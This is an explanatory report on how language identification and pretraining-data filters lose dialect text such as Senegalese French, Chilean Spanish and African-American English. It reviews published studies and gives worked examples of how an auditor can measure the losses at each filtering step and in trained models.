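| Label from the identifier | Posts from Senegal | Posts from France |
|---|---|---|
| French, above the threshold | 830 | 900 |
| French, below the threshold | 120 | 80 |
| Wolof | 25 | 1 |
| English | 10 | 7 |
| Another Romance language | 10 | 8 |
| Not a language | 5 | 4 |

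Recall is 0.95 for Senegal and 0.98 for France. At this sample size, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.03 gap is about 0.014 to 0.046, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Senegal lost 30 more posts than France, and 24 of those were labeled Wolof, which suggests that Wolof words or names are the cause. After the threshold, the gap grows to 0.07, so an auditor who looked only at the labels would miss more than half of it.

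The wrong label a text gets also affects whether it stays in the training data. A French post labeled Wolof goes into the Wolof part of the corpus, and a model may still train on it. A post given one of GlotLID's labels for noise, such as badly converted PDFs, would probably be left out of the corpus.

Comparing the formal and informal sets shows whether text length explains a gap between countries. Suppose the gap between Senegal and France is close to zero for whole formal pages and for formal passages as short as a comment, but 0.03 for informal posts. Length alone can't then explain the gap, and something about informal Senegalese writing is the likelier cause. Within each set, it also helps to score texts separately by length, such as under five words and five to ten words, because an average over all lengths can hide a large loss among the shortest.

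### African-American English on Twitter

The best-documented gap of this kind is between two groups in one country. For *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) took 59.2 million geotagged tweets from 2.8 million users in the United States in 2013. They matched each tweet to a census area, typically of 600 to 3,000 people, and fitted a statistical model that linked words to the racial make-up of the neighbourhoods where people used them. They then collected all the tweets of users whose language the model assigned to either the African-American or the white category with a probability of at least 80%, which gave 830,000 tweets for the African-American category and 7.3 million for the white category.

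The model used no list of dialect features, but the African-American group of tweets contained the features that linguists had described. The habitual *be*, as in "I be tripping", was about 12 times as frequent in that group as in the white group. Of the words most typical of the African-American group, 79.1% were missing from a dictionary of 627,685 words, compared with 58.2% for the white group.

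Blodgett and colleagues ran a popular identifier, langid.py, on both groups and looked up the labels Twitter's own identifier had given the tweets. Twitter's identifier sometimes gave no label, so they counted its errors in two ways.

| Identifier | African-American group, not labelled English | White group, not labelled English |
|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 13.2% | 7.6% |
| Twitter, excluding missing labels | 8.4% | 5.9% |
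| Twitter, including missing labels | 24.4% | 17.6% |

In a manual check of 300 tweets that the identifiers had not labelled English, only 3 were clearly in another language. Almost all of the tweets counted in these percentages were therefore mislabelled. The white group's rates are high too, because tweets are short and full of unusual spellings whoever writes them.

The gap was much wider when they selected individual tweets instead of users. From 2.2 million new tweets sent in 2014, they took those that the model assigned to one category with a probability above 80%. langid.py's recall was 80.1% for the African-American tweets and 96.8% for the white ones. Selecting by tweet favours tweets with the most distinctive words, while a user's full set includes many in ordinary English. An audit of Chile should find the same kind of difference between posts that contain voseo and all posts by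 Chileans.

A simple correction nearly closed the gap. Blodgett and colleagues counted a tweet as English if langid.py labelled it English, or if their own model gave the African-American, white and Hispanic categories a combined probability of at least 90%. Recall rose to 99.5% for the African-American tweets and 99.9% for the white ones. They checked 595 tweets that the combined system labelled English, and all of them were. So langid.py had missed English that software could recognise, at least with a model built from similar tweets.

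Tweet length, which the comparison did not control for, may account for part of the original gap. The tweets most strongly associated with the African-American category averaged about 7 words, compared with about 9 over the whole range. The comparison also covers dialect differences between communities within one country, so its percentages can't be applied to national varieties of French or Spanish.

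### English tweets from 25 countries

Jurgens and colleagues compared countries directly. Their 97.8 million tweets, labelled by author, were in 53 languages and came from 1.5 million users in 197 countries. They trained a new identifier, EquiLID, on these tweets, Wikipedia articles and discussion pages, scripture, European legislation, slang websites and the African-American English tweets from Blodgett and colleagues. EquiLID is a neural network that reads text character by character and labels each word with a language, so it can label a tweet as a mixture of languages.

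On tweets held back from its own collection, EquiLID had a macro-averaged F1, which counts every language equally, of 0.598, compared with 0.234 for langid.py and 0.217 for CLD2, Google's older identifier. When every tweet counted equally, the scores were 0.982, 0.960 and 0.930, so the older systems looked almost as good. On a separate set of tweets in 70 languages, EquiLID's macro-averaged F1 was 0.920, against 0.378 for langid.py. Other researchers had raised langid.py to 0.879 on that set just by retraining it on tweets from the same source, so most of EquiLID's advantage probably comes from its training data.

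Their test by country used the 984,000 tweets that contained health-related English keywords and came from cities in 25 countries. Jurgens and colleagues related recall to each country's Human Development Index (HDI), a number between 0 and 1 that combines life expectancy, education and income. They used logistic regression, which fits a curve of this form, where r is recall and a and b are constants that the fit determines:

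log( r / (1 − r) ) = a + b × HDI

The recall of langid.py and CLD2 fell steadily as countries' Human Development Index (HDI) fell. EquiLID had higher recall at every HDI level and recognised 30% more tweets as English in the least developed countries. The gain in recall was 23.9% for Nigeria (HDI 0.527) and 17.4% for India (HDI 0.624).

The size of these gains is uncertain because the paper doesn't specify whether they are relative or in percentage points. If an older identifier had a recall of 0.75 for Nigeria, a relative gain of 23.9% would raise it to 0.93, and a gain of 23.9 points would raise it to 0.99. The curve is also fitted to 25 countries, any of which may lie well above or below it.

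Poverty does not itself make English harder to identify, so the index must be a proxy for some feature of the tweets. One Nigerian example from the paper, which includes *wat*, *dey* and *nyt* (night), mixes Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based language, with abbreviations that young people use in many countries. The test cannot separate the effects of dialect, abbreviation and mixing with local languages, but it is good evidence that recall for one language can vary with the writer's country. The curve was fitted to English tweets, so it does not predict recall for Spanish tweets from Chile, which ranks high on the index, or French tweets from Senegal, which ranks low.

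Both studies tested systems that corpus builders have mostly replaced with fastText classifiers such as GlotLID and OpenLID. But the older tools still affect newer data. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used langid.py to remove stray English from CommonLID's non-English data, so any short French line it mistook for English is missing from the benchmark.

### Evidence from newer systems

Wong, Adams and Dunn (2025), in *Detecting Linguistic Diversity on Social Media*, ran two more recent identifiers on tweets located in New Zealand: idNet, which covers languages worldwide, and pacificLID, an adaptation for languages of the Pacific. The two gave different labels to 76,007 tweets, or 0.76% of the total, which implies a total of about 10 million. When one labeled a tweet as English and the other as te reo Māori, the Indigenous language of New Zealand, the English label usually came from idNet.

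This measures agreement, not accuracy, because nobody labelled the tweets by hand. If both identifiers mistook a tweet in New Zealand English for Māori, the error would count as a success. Shared errors are quite possible because Dunn helped to build both systems. Most of the tweets are also in English, so a high overall rate of agreement is weak evidence of agreement on the harder ones.

The 0.76% disagreement rate is also difficult to reconcile with the figures for 2018, when the ten most common languages made up 79% of the tweets according to idNet and 72% according to pacificLID. If the two identifiers disagreed on only 0.76% of that year's tweets, these shares could differ by at most 0.76 percentage points. Either the disagreements are concentrated in 2018, or the two calculations cover different tweets.

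Names can cause errors that look like dialect problems. When Ortiz Suarez and colleagues announced CommonLID in February 2026, they included an English line from the web that an identifier had labelled Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana. The line is a reference to an article by Adaobi Onyeakagbu about how Nigeria's 36 states got their names. Apart from the names, its English could come from anywhere. The letter pair *gb* in the surname is common in Dagbani and rare in English, so the surname is the most likely cause.

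Identifiers also mislabel French lines that have no connection to Africa. One identifier labelled a list of headings for rating holiday accommodation as Maltese, and classified a blog greeting in alternating capital and small letters as non-language text. GlotLID labelled a line about investment advice in Mesnil-Saint-Père, a French village, as Dutch. An auditor who collected only the errors from African websites might blame the dialect for failures that also occur in France.

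The largest published case is in FineWeb2. Penedo and colleagues noticed that 2 terabytes of text had been labeled as Dagbani, a language with about a million native speakers and little presence online. Most of it turned out to be English and German. The finished corpus, which covers more than a thousand languages, is 20 terabytes.

A later filter should have caught the error. It requires each document to contain at least two stopwords, which are very common words such as *the*. The team had generated each language's stopword list automatically from its Wikipedia. The Dagbani Wikipedia contained English articles copied over for later translation, so the Dagbani list included English words, and English pages passed the filter. The identifier may have made its mistakes for the same reason, since developers often train identifiers on Wikipedia. The team removed reference sections, articles in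 an unexpected script and articles that the identifier labelled English with over 70% confidence, then rebuilt the list. The new filter removed over 99% of the text labelled Dagbani.

The amount of text doesn't show that the identifier's recall for English was low. If one page in a million is Dagbani, and the identifier finds all of those pages but also labels one in 10,000 of the others Dagbani, its precision for Dagbani is only about 1%. Precision collapsed in the earlier Wolof example for the same reason. The large languages lose just 0.01% of their pages, too few to notice in their recall.

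That loss would matter more if it fell mainly on one country's English. This is conceivable, because the first identifier had already removed the English it was confident about. The English that remained was harder to recognise, and could have included West African English as well as lists, references and pages in several languages. But Penedo and colleagues did not report where the pages came from, and dialect does not easily explain the large amount of German. Grouping the pages by country domain would be a good test. *Geographically-Informed Language Identification* (Dunn and Edwards-Brown, 2024) describes an identifier that considers only the languages expected in a text's region, which would at least not label a page from Germany as Dagbani.

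### Senegalese French and Chilean Spanish

No published study appears to measure a current identifier's recall on Senegalese French or Chilean Spanish. *Learning about Spanish dialects through Twitter* (2015) uses 106 million geolocated tweets, mostly from Spain and Latin America, but a language identifier selected them, so they can't be used to measure recall. For both varieties, the amount of text that identifiers miss has to be inferred from other evidence.

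The most plausible guess is that identifiers handle edited text from Senegal and Chile well and lose mainly short, informal or mixed-language text. A Dakar newspaper and a Chilean ministry both write something close to the standard language, and OpenLID's near-perfect F1 for French came from edited sentences. Identifiers have long struggled with informal text. In *Where in the World are You?* (2013), none of the identifiers matched human readers on tweets, which were short, informal and sometimes in several languages. *AfroScope* (2026), a framework for identifying African languages, still lists web text and informal writing among the areas where its performance may be brittle.

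Edited text isn't always easy to identify, however. *Sorting the Babble in Babel* (2025) tested identifiers on records of scholarly publications. CLD2's recall for Spanish was between 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which parts of the record the test used, while fastText's was between 0.90 and 0.93. Such records are carefully written but, like headlines and website menus, can be short and full of names and technical terms. Auditors should therefore not assume that recall will be high on text from a formal source.

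Short sentences in standard Spanish also cause some errors. Tichý and Libovický collected 546 sentences, averaging 6.5 words, that annotators accepted as Spanish but not as Catalan. OpenLID's F1 for Spanish was 0.96, GlotLID's 0.94 and fastText's 0.93. None of the sentences has a country label, so these scores are at most a rough baseline for Chilean comments, which may also contain voseo and omit accents. When Tichý and Libovický removed the accents from Czech, Slovak and Vietnamese text, most systems' scores fell from almost perfect to somewhere above 0.80. Spanish uses fewer accents, so removing them would probably lower the scores less.

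In Senegal, the main difficulty is likely to be text that mixes French and Wolof. According to *Kallaama* (2024), a dataset of recorded speech in Senegalese languages, people on social networks respond mainly in Wolof to articles written in French. *Opportunities and Challenges of Natural Language Processing for Low-Resource Senegalese Languages* notes that urban Wolof has also borrowed extensively from French. A comment with several French words may therefore be ordinary Wolof, correctly labeled. Counting every such comment as misidentified French would exaggerate how much French is lost.

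The auditor should also score texts in the units that the corpus builder used, even if a test on single comments gives more dramatic results. FineWeb2 assigns one language to each document. If a page has a long French article followed by comments, and the text extractor keeps the comments, the whole page will probably be labeled French because of the article. Comments on pages of their own are more likely to get another label.

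Losses limited to informal text would hardly lower a country's overall recall, but they could still change what a model learns. For Chile, they could remove much of the voseo, and with it much of what makes the text recognisably Chilean.

An auditor can get a first estimate for formal text without building a test set. The auditor can sort the .sn pages in the unfiltered version of FineWeb2 by label and have Senegalese readers check a sample of those not labeled French. Suppose 90,000 pages are correctly labeled French and 10,000 have other labels. If the readers check 1,000 of those 10,000 and find that 200 are in French, about 2,000 French pages were mislabeled, and recall is roughly 90,000 / 92,000, or 0.98. The true recall would be lower, because the unfiltered version already excludes pages that the first identifier labeled English and pages that fell below the confidence threshold.

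## What later filters remove

Corpus builders can still discard a page from Dakar before training even if it has the correct French label. They remove pages that have low confidence scores, fail simple word tests, contain improbable wording, score badly on a quality classifier, or nearly copy other pages. Any of these filters may keep a smaller share of dialect text than of standard text. To find out, an auditor can run the test sets from Senegal and France through each filter and compare the share of each that remains.

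### Losses at several steps

Small differences at each filtering step can add up to a large one. As an invented example, suppose 10% of the pages labelled French are in a regional dialect.

| Step | Survival of standard pages | Survival of dialect pages | Dialect share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 0.99 | 0.90 | 9.2% |
| Word tests and similar rules | 0.90 | 0.70 | 7.3% |
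| Quality classifier | 0.80 | 0.60 | 5.6% |

Multiplying the rates gives an overall survival of 0.713 for standard pages (S) and 0.378 for dialect pages (D). If d is the dialect's share at the start, then

share after filtering = d × D / ( d × D + (1 − d) × S )

which is 0.0378 / (0.0378 + 0.6415), or about 5.6%. The dialect has lost almost half its share. The builder, who sees only that 68% of all French pages survived, has no reason to notice.

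The auditor should measure each filter's removal rate on the texts that survived the previous steps. Two filters that would each remove 30% of dialect pages on its own leave 49% of them if they act independently, but 70% if they remove the same pages.

### Confidence thresholds and word tests

Confidence thresholds can remove correctly labelled dialect text, and they differ widely between corpora. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists thresholds of 0.50 for the CCNet pipeline, 0.65 for RefinedWeb and 0.99 for C4, although C4 used a different language identifier, so its scores may not be comparable.

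Dialect text is less likely to fail the stopword test. A widely used English version checks for *the*, *be*, *to*, *of*, *and*, *that*, *have* and *with*. Chilean voseo doesn't change *de*, *que* or *la*, so almost any Chilean paragraph will pass. Short comments in phonetic spelling are more likely to fail. The invented example *jsé pa ki c*, for *je ne sais pas qui c'est* ("I don't know who it is"), contains no stopword in its standard spelling. People write like this in France too, so only a comparison between countries can show whether Senegal loses more text.

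Other rules check features such as word length, repetition and the share of lines that end in punctuation. For one group of these rules, Penedo and colleagues set each language's cut-offs at the values that would remove the most extreme 10% of its Wikipedia. A page of comments can fail because it is laid out differently from an encyclopedia article. Many pipelines also have a minimum length that a single comment would fail wherever it came from, so the auditor should test whole pages with the comments in place.

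### English pages from different regions

*AboutMe* has the broadest evidence on how filters treat text from different places, though only for English. Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page and took one other random page from each. They used software to find place names on the "about" pages and assigned each site to the country it mentioned most. This method located 63% of the sites, compared with about 10% using country domains, and a manual check put its accuracy at 91%.

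They then applied ten filters to the random pages: four language identifiers, five quality scores based on reference texts such as Wikipedia, and a set of rules from Gopher, an earlier language model. For the scored filters, they simulated removing roughly the lowest tenth of pages. CLD2, one of the language identifiers, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. The Gopher rules removed 31% of pages associated with Eastern Asia and 26% of those associated with Northern Europe, a smaller gap.

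Some of this reflects subject matter, because 29% of the East Asian sites fell into a single group of product and equipment pages, which most filters score badly. But Asia still had the lowest scores from all four identifiers after Lucy and colleagues controlled for topic and page length. They found that scores were low because identifiers mislabelled English paragraphs full of names of products, people and places, and because some pages also contained other languages, such as a Chinese translation beside the English text. A Senegalese page with French and Wolof side by side could score lower for the same reason.

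The Gopher rules removed a smaller share of pages by individuals (25.9%) than by organisations (28.3%), whose pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. The rules may therefore be more likely to keep a Chilean blog than a Chilean shop's website.

The study probably understates regional gaps. It sampled only pages that fastText had scored above 0.5 for English, so it missed the English that identifiers handle worst. It also tested each filter separately, so its rates can't simply be multiplied to estimate the filters' combined effect.

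### Perplexity and place of origin

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of N words,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ) )

where p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gives the i-th word after reading the words before it. If every word has a probability of 1/100, the perplexity is 100. CCNet trains a model on each language's Wikipedia and ranks web pages by perplexity, so that a developer can keep the most predictable third or two thirds. Dialect words raise a page's perplexity, and so does any style unlike Wikipedia's.

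Dunn (2024), in *Validating and Exploring Large Geographic Corpora*, changed the reference text to avoid this. He trained a separate model for every pair of language and country with at least 5 million words, such as German from Switzerland, and compared each document with others from the same place. The score uses the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance from the median:

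z = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

Here x is the document's log probability, and Dunn discarded documents with z above 3 or below −3. Suppose a page in Swiss German has a log probability of −7.0 under a model of all German, where the median is −5.0 and the MAD is 0.4. Its z is −3.4, so it would be discarded. Under a Swiss model, the same page might score −5.4 against a median of −5.2, giving a z of −0.3, so it would be kept. The rule also removes text that is too predictable, such as long lists of near-identical table headings.

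Dunn tested the method by inserting random words from other languages into texts. The method kept texts with a few foreign words and removed nearly all of those with many, so it would probably keep a French comment with one or two Wolof words.

### What cleaning did to different regions

Dunn filtered a 427-billion-word version of the Corpus of Global Language Use in three steps. First, he ran a second language identifier and kept only documents on which it agreed with the first, which removed 95 billion words. Next, he removed passages whose text exactly matched another passage, which removed 113 billion. Finally, outlier detection removed 6 billion. The table shows the share of words that survived each step, calculated from Dunn's totals.

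| Region | Identifiers agree | Deduplication | Outlier detection | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 91% | 75% | 99% | 68% |
| Western Europe | 76% | 72% | 97% | 53% |
| South America without Brazil | 79% | 66% | 98% | 51% |
| North America | 69% | 75% | 98% | 51% |
| Southern Africa | 90% | 42% | 94% | 36% |
| East Asia | 76% | 21% | 94% | 15% |
| World | 78% | 66% | 97% | 50% |

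Dunn concludes that standard cleaning can accidentally exclude under-represented populations, but the regional totals are mixed. Sub-Saharan Africa kept more of its text than Western Europe or North America, and its share of the corpus rose from 1.5% to 2.0%. East Asia lost the most, with deduplication removing almost four fifths of its remaining text. That step reduced Chinese from 6.7% of the corpus to 1.2%. Because the loss was spread over many countries, Dunn attributes it to a method that works unequally across languages.

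To check whether the surviving text was better, Dunn compared it with tweets from the same country and with standard samples of each language. Chilean Spanish became more similar to Chilean tweets at every step, most of all after deduplication. French text also moved closer to local tweets, but outside France it moved slightly further from the standard samples. Dunn attributes this to the samples not capturing French dialects, so an accurate corpus of Senegalese French should look less like them. Someone who used only the standard samples would have concluded that cleaning made the text worse. However, removing menus and advertisements could also make web text more like tweets, so the comparison doesn't show how much dialect the steps removed.

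The final corpus has 2.85 billion words of Spanish from Chile, more than the 1.84 billion from Mexico. Dunn's list of the 105 largest non-English collections, which goes down to 51 million words, includes 62 million words of French from Gabon but nothing from Senegal. Argentina's Spanish is missing too, which suggests that gaps in the original collection matter at least as much as the cleaning.

### Near-copies

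FineWeb2 finds near-copies with a method called MinHash. It computes 14 groups of eight hashes from each document's five-word sequences, and treats two documents as copies if all eight hashes match in at least one group. If s is the share of distinct sequences that two documents have in common,

probability of a match = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This is 5% when s is 0.5, 56% when it is 0.7 and over 99.9% when it is 0.9.

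Suppose a Dakar newspaper prints a 500-word agency report and changes one word to a Senegalese one. The change affects five of the five-word sequences, so the two versions share 491 of their 501 distinct sequences, and MinHash will almost certainly match them. The pipeline keeps one copy, which may be the version published in Paris. If the Dakar editor had changed every tenth word, the similarity s would be a third and the chance of a match only 0.2%. Deduplication therefore mainly removes lightly adapted text, which contains little dialect.

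The later step of repeating documents in training may matter more. Penedo and colleagues propose repeating some documents up to ten times, depending on how many copies the crawl contained. In their French data, documents without copies were of below-average quality by their filters, so these get a weight of one. A post that appears only on a small Senegalese blog would count once, while an article reprinted by several sites could count ten times. FineWeb2's files record the number of copies of each document, so an auditor can compare the average weights of .sn and .fr pages. Measuring what deduplication removed is harder, because the released "unfiltered" version is already deduplicated.

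### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier scores pages for properties such as educational value, and the corpus builder keeps those above a cut-off. Some cut-offs are very strict. FineWeb-Edu, an English corpus made this way, retains 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in FineWeb, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

A strict cut-off magnifies small differences in scores. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and dialect pages average half a standard deviation below standard-language pages. A filter that keeps 90% of standard-language pages keeps 78% of dialect pages, but one that keeps 10% of standard-language pages keeps only 3.7% of dialect pages.

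The training data of quality classifiers is a reason to expect lower scores for informal dialect. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, trained classifiers to separate exam questions, instructions with answers and encyclopedic text from random FineWeb2 pages. They assumed that the random pages were mostly "boilerplate, informal prose, or noise". A classifier trained on these examples learns to give a chatty Chilean blog post a low score, as it does boilerplate.

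Vocabulary may matter less than genre. One classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic ranked French pages much as a classifier trained on French did (a correlation of 0.88). A small model trained on the French pages selected by the Nordic classifier had a slightly higher average score than one trained on the French classifier's selection. The Nordic classifier had probably learned to recognise structure or formatting. If so, an article from a Dakar newspaper could score as well as one from Paris, and the comments below either would score badly.

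Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, measured the effect of style on classifier scores. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information, then scored both versions with three classifiers. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores rose in all 26 subject areas. Depending on the classifier, 5% to 7% of pages scored 2 or lower in the original but passed a cut-off of 3 when rewritten. The study did not test dialect, but the same design would work for it. A researcher could rewrite Senegalese or Chilean pages in standard language, change nothing else, and compare the scores.

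One recent result seems more reassuring. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) found no added regional or cultural bias in models trained on the top 10% of web pages in each language. To rank the pages, they translated some into English, scored the translations with English classifiers, and trained a multilingual classifier to predict those scores from the original text. On a test of regional knowledge in French, their model scored 0.415, and a model trained with an existing multilingual classifier scored 0.394. On questions about French culture, their model scored lower, 0.571 against 0.643, a difference of about one answer in 14.

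These tests measure what a model knows about France, Brazil or Japan, and a model can learn about France from pages in standard French. The comparison model had also trained on a strictly filtered top 10%, so dialect that both filters removed would not affect the result. A cut-off chosen for a whole language can also work badly for some of the countries where it is spoken. *propella-1* (2026) makes the same argument about languages rather than countries, after finding that French, Spanish and four other languages in FineWeb2 differ in their mix of content and quality.

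Strict filtering may also be less necessary than builders assume. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared standard filtered corpora with more loosely filtered ones and unfiltered Common Crawl, and found pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text.

### African-American English in 12 corpora

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 mostly English pretraining corpora for African-American English, which they call African American Language. They counted the documents for which this was the most likely variety, according to a statistical model that Blodgett and colleagues had built from tweets.

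| Corpus | Documents labelled African-American English |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

They treat FineWeb-Edu, which selects strictly for educational text, as a baseline, so the lowest figure they emphasise is RedPajama's 0.007%. RedPajama-v2, the least filtered corpus, has the most dialect text.

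Even these percentages are probably too high. Three native speakers read 1,054 documents from C4. They found recognisable features of African-American English in 45% of the documents that the model scored between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those it scored above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms or names of rappers.

The documents with genuine dialect features were often poor examples of everyday language. The readers thought 51% of those in C4 were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker, and most of these did not seem to be written by a person. Others were company advertisements imitating the dialect. About 12% of the documents that the model had labelled African-American English shared long phrases with hip hop lyrics. The readers also judged 28.9% inappropriate for a language model to produce and 24.5% stereotyping, but they agreed so little on these two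 questions that the exact percentages are unreliable.

Deas and colleagues then ran 16 filters on web pages from RedPajama-v2, and 13 gave lower average scores to African-American English than to the English associated with white Americans. This evidence is limited because they selected pages that the model scored at 0.8 or above. Most C4 documents in that range had no dialect features, so the filters may have been giving low scores to lists of search terms. The pages were also shorter on average, and an average score doesn't determine how many pages a cut-off would remove.

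Their counts for C4 allow a more direct estimate. C4's builders used a block list to remove every page that contained a listed word. The list kept 92% of all documents (365 million of 395 million) but only 63% of those labelled African-American English (280,604 of 447,032). Some of the removed pages were offensive, as intended, but the list also changed how common some grammatical features were. Sentences without *is* or *are*, such as "he running", were the most frequent feature before the block list and much less prominent after it.

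Block lists can also remove text about a place. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined English sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. A list of sexual terms accounted for 99.3% of the flagged sentences that mentioned Central Americans. The sample left out sentences that no filter had flagged, so this figure doesn't show what share of all mentions of Central Americans the list removes. Human readers would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences.

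### Survival by country

An auditor can use web addresses to calculate how much text survives the filters across a whole corpus. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) provides region labels for the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb2. The labeling program looks up each address in a table of 1.3 million known sites and sections of sites. If that fails, it uses clues such as the country domain. It never reads the page, so unusual language cannot affect the label. It found a region for 25.6% of documents.

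The auditor can run the same program on FineWeb2's unfiltered version and divide the number of French pages from Senegal after filtering by the number before. The result is the share of pages the filters kept, which the auditor can compare with the share for France.

The program's region labels are rough. In a sample of 1,000 addresses it had labelled with high confidence, 41% of the labels matched the region declared in the page's code and 22% matched the location of the server. Neither is a reliable guide; a Senegalese newspaper, for example, may rent a server in France. Wrong labels would usually make the gap in survival rates look smaller. If the true rates were 0.60 for Senegal and 0.80 for France, and a fifth of the pages labelled Senegalese were actually French, the measured rate for Senegal would be 0.64.

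## Measuring the gap in trained language models

An auditor can also test the finished model. If few Senegalese pages reached its training data, it should handle text from Dakar worse than text from Lyon. Researchers check this by measuring how well the model predicts comparable texts from different places, or by asking it about regional words and grammar. Both methods work without access to the training data, which most developers keep private. But without that access, researchers may not be able to tell whether a poor result comes from missing text or from something else.

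### Perplexity by place

A language model's loss is its average surprisal per word, and perplexity is the exponential of that loss. Corpus builders use the perplexity of a model they trust to judge pages. Researchers can also judge a model by measuring its perplexity on comparable texts from many places.

Dunn and colleagues measured the perplexity of two families of language models from 2022, OPT and BLOOM, on their keyword-balanced sub-corpora of English tweets from 130 countries. Facebook trained OPT on English text, and the international project BigScience trained BLOOM on text in 46 languages. The researchers tested three sizes of each, up to about 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards.

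Raw perplexities vary from model to model, so they standardised them:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Here x is the perplexity of one sub-corpus, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated over all the sub-corpora for that model. A score of 0 is average, and a score of −1 means the model fits that place's English one standard deviation better than average. If the models fitted English equally well everywhere, every country would score about 0.

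| Country | OPT, largest version | BLOOM, largest version |
|---|---|---|
| United States | −1.17 | −1.01 |
| United Kingdom | −0.84 | −0.89 |
| Canada | −0.79 | −0.86 |
| Australia | −0.23 | −0.34 |
| Nigeria | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| France | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Philippines | 1.01 | 1.52 |
| India | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Malaysia | 1.38 | 1.16 |

Countries where most people grow up speaking English have the best scores as a group, but English tweets from Argentina, Spain and Mongolia fitted BLOOM better than those from Australia did. Mongolia has no established dialect of English, so its result probably depends on who tweets in English from there.

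The averages also hide large differences within some countries. The standard deviation between cities was 0.19 in the United Kingdom and 1.29 in India. India's standard deviation is larger than the gap between its average and the world average, so the models probably fit some Indian cities as well as they fit an average place.

The scores seem to depend little on which tweets were sampled. For 153 places with plenty of tweets, Dunn and colleagues split the sub-corpora into two periods and found a significant difference in scores in five places for OPT and four for BLOOM. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about eight for each model.

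Largely the same places were also hard for both families, and for larger and smaller models. Correlations between OPT models of different sizes were 0.93 or higher, and those between OPT and BLOOM models were in the upper 0.80s, except for the smallest BLOOM model. No simple social factor explained the pattern. The models did not fit more populous or richer countries better, nor cities with more international air travel.

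Nobody has published the geography of either corpus, but Dunn and colleagues suggest that these scores are indirect evidence of where the training text came from. An auditor would like to make the same inference about Senegal.

### Names, topics and predictability

The trouble is that some texts are harder to predict than others, whatever a model has read. On average, a model's loss on a kind of text has two parts:

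loss = entropy + misfit

Entropy is the lowest average loss that any model could reach on that kind of text, even after reading an unlimited amount of it. Misfit is the extra loss of a model that expects the wrong mix of words. A shortage of training text can only affect the misfit. Here is an invented example for two cities:

| | Entropy | Misfit | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 33 |
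| City B | 3.4 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 55 |

City B's perplexity is much higher, but four fifths of the gap in loss comes from the higher entropy of its text, which may be because its people mix two languages or spell in more varied ways. More training text from City B would lower its loss from 4.0 to 3.4 at best.

The agreement between OPT and BLOOM doesn't show whether the gap comes from the training data or from the texts themselves. Both model families may have learned from the same unbalanced web text, but inherently unpredictable texts would also be hard for both.

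Unfamiliar names also raise perplexity. Suppose that a familiar name adds 5 units of loss and an unfamiliar one adds 13. In a 16-word tweet, having the unfamiliar name instead of the familiar one increases the average loss by 8/16 = 0.5 and the perplexity by 65%. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025), a test of language models' knowledge of time and place, used the perplexity of place names to estimate how familiar a model was with each location. Dunn and colleagues accept that their scores could reflect knowledge of local names as well as local English. Their keywords also only partly control for topic.

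High loss on names can still be evidence of a corpus gap. If a model assigns *Mbour* a low probability, its training data probably contained little text about Senegal. But a model could learn the name from articles written in Paris, so loss on names is weak evidence about dialect. An auditor can score each text with and without its names, as in the test of identifiers. The auditor could also train a small model on each place's own text to estimate its entropy, then subtract that model's loss from the loss of the model under test, though the result is rough when a place has little text.

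The method needs the probability of every word, which companies often do not provide for their closed models. It is easy to run on open models, including ones newer than OPT and BLOOM.

### Standard and dialect versions of the same text

A comparison is cleaner if the two texts mean the same thing. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) compared standard American English with other kinds of English, mainly African-American English, on models from the more recent Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. The texts came from three collections: tweets paired with human rewrites, reasoning problems in both varieties, and standard sentences converted to dialect by grammatical rules. A separate model scored the similarity in meaning between the tweets and their rewrites at 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated pairs.

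The first difference is in the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into the short pieces a model reads. It keeps frequent words whole and splits rare forms, so *building* may be one token while *buildin'* becomes three. African-American English needed 0.07 more tokens per word on average, but the rule-generated versions of Indian and Singaporean English were shorter than the standard ones.

The difference in loss was much larger. On 1,200 pairs of problems, all nine base models (models that have had only their first training) had a higher loss on the African-American English version. The gap averaged 0.56 and ranged from 0.47 to 0.66 across models. A gap of 0.56 means a perplexity 1.75 times as high. Both versions state the same problem, so a difference in topic cannot explain the gap. A difference in entropy could still explain at least part of it, because dialect spelling is less fixed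 than standard spelling.

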